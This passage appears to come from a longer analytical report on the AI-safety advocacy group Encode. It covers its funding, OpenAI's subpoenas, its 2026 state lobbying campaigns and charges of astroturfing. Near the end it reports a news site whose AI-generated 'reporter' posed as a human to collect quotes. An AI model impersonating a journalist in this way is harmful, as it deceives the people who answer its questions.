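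The order of events also doesn't show what has happened since. With $516,000 recommended in one year, losing Tallinn's support would hurt Encode. Its staff could think twice before taking a position he disliked, even without an order from anyone at SFF. The $234,000 advance came in the same year as SB 53, so his money may well have helped pay for that campaign. SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, with no annual audits or shutdown requirement, so Encode's demands in California did not grow with its safety funding. But the veto of SB 1047 is enough to explain that, and the grant records contain no case in which Encode and Tallinn wanted different things.

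## OpenAI's subpoenas, the 2026 state campaigns and the question of popular support

In August 2025, OpenAI tried unsuccessfully to get a complete list of Encode's donors as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. Most of what Sneha Revanur has said publicly about Encode's motives came in response to that attempt. A few months later, the Washington Examiner accused Encode of using left-wing money to divide Republicans over AI.

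### What OpenAI demanded, and why

Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring into a for-profit company. In December 2024, Encode submitted an amicus brief, a filing in which an outsider to a lawsuit offers the court its views. In its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Encode supported only Musk's request to block the restructuring. It argued that OpenAI's nonprofit board had a legal duty to put safety first, and that a for-profit board would have to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders.

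OpenAI responded eight months later with two subpoenas, one to Encode's corporate address and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's at his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's reasons that October, after Calvin described the visit in a post that drew millions of views. Kwon found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk. He wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI", and he called subpoenas a routine way to find out.

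The first of these reasons is weak, because a safety group could have opposed the restructuring without a secret sponsor. Many people in AI safety had their own objections to it, and Encode (2024) announced its brief with supporting statements from two of the best known, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

Kwon's question about competitors was better. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, put it more sharply in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She wanted to know whether the critics' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". In Encode's case, Jaan Tallinn may well have held such a stake in Anthropic. But OpenAI didn't need a subpoena to discover that he was a likely donor, because SFF had already published its 2024 recommendation for Encode. Neither Kwon nor O'Leary mentioned him in the remarks that reporters quoted.

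Kwon also posted the list of documents that OpenAI wanted, and thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced it in full. (Thezvi is Zvi Mowshowitz, who sat on the SFF panel behind most of Encode's 2025 recommendation, and his commentary is fiercely on Encode's side.) Most of the nine requests concerned Musk or his bid to buy OpenAI, though two of these also covered Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, which really was one of Encode's donors. Three requests went much further:

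- every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure
- all documents and communications about SB 53, which was then still before the California legislature

Calvin objected most to the demand about SB 53. He said it would have covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and he accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon replied that lawyers always ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Calvin pointed to a letter in which the company urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to certain federal or European safety schemes.

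### Encode's answer and the outcome

*A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Encode formally responded that Musk did not fund it and that it would therefore hand over nothing. Calvin added in his post that nobody at Encode had ever spoken to Musk. He also said that OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon gave a slightly different but compatible account, saying that Calvin's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. OpenAI never got its list, and Kwon said that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gathers evidence, had closed.

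The subpoenas are evidence of what OpenAI suspected, or at least of what it was willing to spend money investigating, but not of who funds Encode. In American civil cases, a party's lawyers can issue a subpoena without first convincing a judge that it is likely to turn anything up. In at least one case, OpenAI's grounds for suspicion were very weak. It suspected that Musk was behind another of its critics, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the name came from the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

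Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven nonprofits that had reported receiving subpoenas. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told her it was "really hard" to see how the groups' funding was relevant to the Musk case, given how speculative the links to Musk were. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, said that several of the groups had filed nothing in the case, though all had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked with some of them, so he was not neutral. In August, a judge in the case had said that the court was reconsidering how much evidence OpenAI could seek about Musk's plans for the company, "having seen the scope of the discovery". That remark was about OpenAI's conduct in general, not about Encode.

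Page also argued that OpenAI could have learned who paid for Encode's effort by reading the brief, which is only partly right. Encode declared there that nobody except itself and its lawyers had contributed money "intended to fund the preparation or submission of this brief". The declaration rules out outside donations for the brief itself, but it doesn't cover general support for Encode.

Encode had good reasons to refuse the demand as written. Handing over its messages about SB 53 would have exposed people who had spoken to it in confidence, some of them about OpenAI. But it could have published its donors' names and gifts on its own terms, which would have done it much less harm. Kwon's complaint about disclosure therefore still stands, though there is no evidence for the theory about Musk.

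### Revanur's changing tone

Revanur first replied in the same Decoder report, saying that Encode respected OpenAI and wanted its mission to succeed. She said Encode had got involved to see that powerful technology was developed openly and responsibly, and that "any suggestion to the contrary is false and a distraction".

She later went further in a statement on Twitter, calling OpenAI's concerns about collusion "reasonable" and saying that people criticised the company disproportionately, though she still said it had fallen well below the standards it should hold itself to. When 80,000 Hours interviewed her in 2026, the interviewer read parts of the statement back to her and suggested that she had been trying to appease OpenAI.

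Revanur didn't really dispute this. She said she had wanted the public to know about the incident, but had also wanted to be able to work with OpenAI afterwards. Encode would meet the company's lobbyists in every state where it backed a bill, so it needed "some inroads there". She thought events had since vindicated her. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill requiring outside audits, a requirement it had opposed when SB 53 was under discussion, and she said relations had improved "quite a bit". She didn't give Encode sole credit for the change, and guessed that pressure from OpenAI's own researchers had also contributed.

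The explanation is sensible for a lobbyist, but it makes the word "reasonable" hard to interpret. If she chose the word to keep a door open, it tells us little about whether she thought the suspicion was fair. She never told 80,000 Hours whether she chose it for that reason or because she believed it.

The exchange also bears on the claim that donors direct Encode. It shows that Encode softened its public statements about a company it was trying to regulate, because it wanted that company's cooperation. That is ordinary politics and was probably wise, but it is better evidence of outside influence on Encode's statements than the grant records provide. There is no public record of a donor getting Encode to change what it says.

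### Liberal money in Republican states

In early 2026 the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, reported on Encode's work in Utah. On 14 January, Encode gave $10,000 to the state senate campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. Soon afterwards, Fiefia introduced HB 286, which would require AI companies to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The White House called the bill "unfixable". Encode endorsed it and paid for a poll that found broad support for it. Encode also paid for mass texts that cited the poll, blamed "an unelected White House bureaucrat" for the opposition, and urged people to press their representatives to vote for the bill.

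A second article, the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), also covered Nebraska and Tennessee. Encode's partner in all three states was the Secure AI Project, whose chief executive spent seven years at what is now Coefficient Giving. In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same lobbying firm within days of each other in early January and together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying by mid-March. A Republican introduced an AI transparency bill there on 15 January. In Tennessee, the two groups ran Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promoted a commissioned poll showing overwhelming support for a similar bill.

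These articles report the facts of the campaigns carefully, and those facts show a coordinated effort by two outside groups. Encode's donation probably didn't buy the bill, though its timing looks bad. More plausibly, Encode gave money to a politician who already agreed with it. A Secure AI Project analyst had registered as a lobbyist in Utah the previous October, so preparations were likely under way well before Encode donated. Fiefia did not respond to the Examiner's questions.

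The case that Encode is partisan is more mixed. The Examiner found that several of its staff had worked for Democrats or progressive groups, which is decent evidence of how they vote, and that some list pronouns on LinkedIn, which is much weaker evidence. It also found that Encode's blog no longer carries its old posts criticising Immigration and Customs Enforcement and racial bias in algorithms, and that Revanur no longer lists an internship with the Democratic congresswoman Cori Bush. An organisation that wants Republican votes has an obvious motive to make these changes. The Examiner's coverage of Encode's funding concentrated on liberal foundations such as Omidyar's and left out the safety donors.

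Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied to both articles. He told the Examiner that responsible AI was "not a Republican or Democratic issue", and that in Utah Encode had worked with politicians, organisations and bereaved or injured families from both parties. His best example was the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sexual deepfakes, on which Encode had worked with Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration. He replied more briefly to the second article, saying that Encode was a nonpartisan nonprofit and worked with policymakers "across both parties".

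Encode's record in Democratic states supports him more than these statements do. The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills would all make AI companies publish safety plans, as SB 53 does in California. If Encode's main aim were to split the Republican Party, it would have had no reason to spend years pressing the same demand on Democratic governors. It does change its pitch to suit the audience, though. The 2024 Hollywood letter appealed to Newsom's legacy as a progressive, while in Utah Encode complained about a White House bureaucrat. Most lobbyists do this, but a conservative who read both messages could understandably feel manipulated.

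In September 2026 the complaint about left-wing politics merged with the older one about effective altruism. Forlini reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called their ideology "dangerous". The movement is an easy target for a Republican administration because 70% of its members described themselves as left-leaning in a 2024 survey. Both officials criticised the movement as a whole and did not mention Encode. Their remarks add no evidence about Encode's donors, but they probably make the effective-altruist label more damaging for any group trying to win over Republican legislators.

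### Did people know who was behind the campaigns?

Whether Encode was astroturfing depends on whether it hid its sponsorship from the people it was addressing or invented supporters. Neither Billen's party-neutral policy nor the staff's Democratic past settles that question.

| Practice | Audience | Did they know the sponsor? |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to Fiefia | Fiefia | Yes |
| Lobbyists in three states | Legislators | Yes, through public registration |
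| Utah poll | Legislators and the public | Unclear |
| Mass texts in Utah | Voters | Unclear |
| Tennesseans for AI Safety | Tennessee residents | Unclear |

The donation and the lobbying were open, and objections to them are objections to money in politics. The poll is a little harder to judge. The Secure AI Project, which helped commission it, said that 91% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats supported the bill. Agreement that high often means the question made the bill sound attractive and left out the case against it. But a slanted question is a different fault from a hidden sponsor, and the respondents were presumably real people.

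The Examiner doesn't report whether the text messages named Encode, and any judgment of them depends on that. If they did, a voter in Utah could have looked the group up and discounted its advice. Otherwise, the voter may have mistaken a professional campaign from outside the state for a local one. In that case, the replies to legislators would still have come from real constituents, but Encode would have hidden its part in prompting them.

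Tennesseans for AI Safety comes closest to astroturfing. Its name suggests a group of local residents, but the two organisations running it are based in Washington and San Francisco. It resembles Friends of Glass, the citizens' movement backed by bottle manufacturers. If the Tennessee group told people who was running it, the name is only branding. Otherwise, it fails the test of an open sponsor, even if every Tennessean who joined was sincere. The Examiner doesn't report what the group disclosed or whether it had local members, and Billen doesn't address either point in published answers.

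The other side's response to the Tennessee bill also included an email that Calvin received in April 2026 from a "Michael Chen" of The Wire by Acutus, a news site. The email gave the article's title in advance, asked loaded questions and offered only a written interview. Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston, who investigated the site for Model Republic. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) concluded that Chen was almost certainly software. An AI-text detector flagged 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly so. The site's public code also included instructions for an "AI interviewer" and a button for generating story drafts.

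Johnston has a stake in the dispute. He leads the Midas Project, the watchdog group that runs Model Republic, but does not mention this role in his article. OpenAI subpoenaed both him and the group in 2025, and SFF has funded both the group and Encode. His evidence about the code is strong, however, and anyone can check it.

Johnston's evidence about who paid is much weaker. The president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, was one of the few people to share the site's articles. Novus lists the consultancy Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) whose main funders include OpenAI's president. Johnston inferred that the super PAC might be using the site, but he had no evidence of a payment or instruction. This is guilt by association, which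 Encode's critics also used in 2024, and it deserves the same caution. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future both distanced themselves from the site, which has published nothing new since the story broke.

Acutus fits the definition of astroturfing better than anything the Examiner found, regardless of who paid for it. Its anonymous operators called its output independent journalism and used an invented reporter to collect quotes from real people.

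### "The voice of the people"

Revanur does not use the word "astroturfing" in the 80,000 Hours interview, and she seems not to have published a reply that answers the charge by name. Her comments on the end of Encode's volunteer network come closest to an answer.

The interviewer asked why Encode had moved away from grassroots organising just as the public was becoming angry about AI. Revanur said grassroots networks were "really, really hard" to build, particularly with unpaid school and college students. She said Encode could get many of them to call their members of Congress, which was exciting, but this rarely produced the political results Encode wanted.

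Her second reason was honesty. She said that people disagree about AI and many have only vague opinions, so it was "almost impossible" for her to claim "I am the voice of the people". She did not want to "play up support that might not actually be there". Encode now brings in groups that already have views, such as child-safety organisations and mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, and lets them speak for themselves.

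This is a good answer to the accusation of manufactured support, because a group that doesn't claim to speak for the public has less reason to fake public approval. But it also concedes that Encode is now a professional lobbying organisation with allies but no mass membership, and that its influence depends on its staff, partners and donors. Choosing which bereaved parents speak to a legislator is also a form of influence, even if Encode never changes what they say.

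Revanur also remarked in passing that she could not have claimed to be the people's voice under the old arrangement either. Yet in December 2024 Encode told the court that it was a network of more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, "uniquely qualified as a voice representing the public interest" because it represented a movement of young people. By the standard she set in 2026, that claim was too strong, though courts expect some exaggeration in such introductions and the volunteer figure may have been accurate.

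Some of the 2026 campaigning is also hard to reconcile with that standard. Encode's texts in Utah presented a White House official as blocking what Utahns wanted. Encode based this on a poll it had paid for, about a bill that was only days old and that few respondents can have read.
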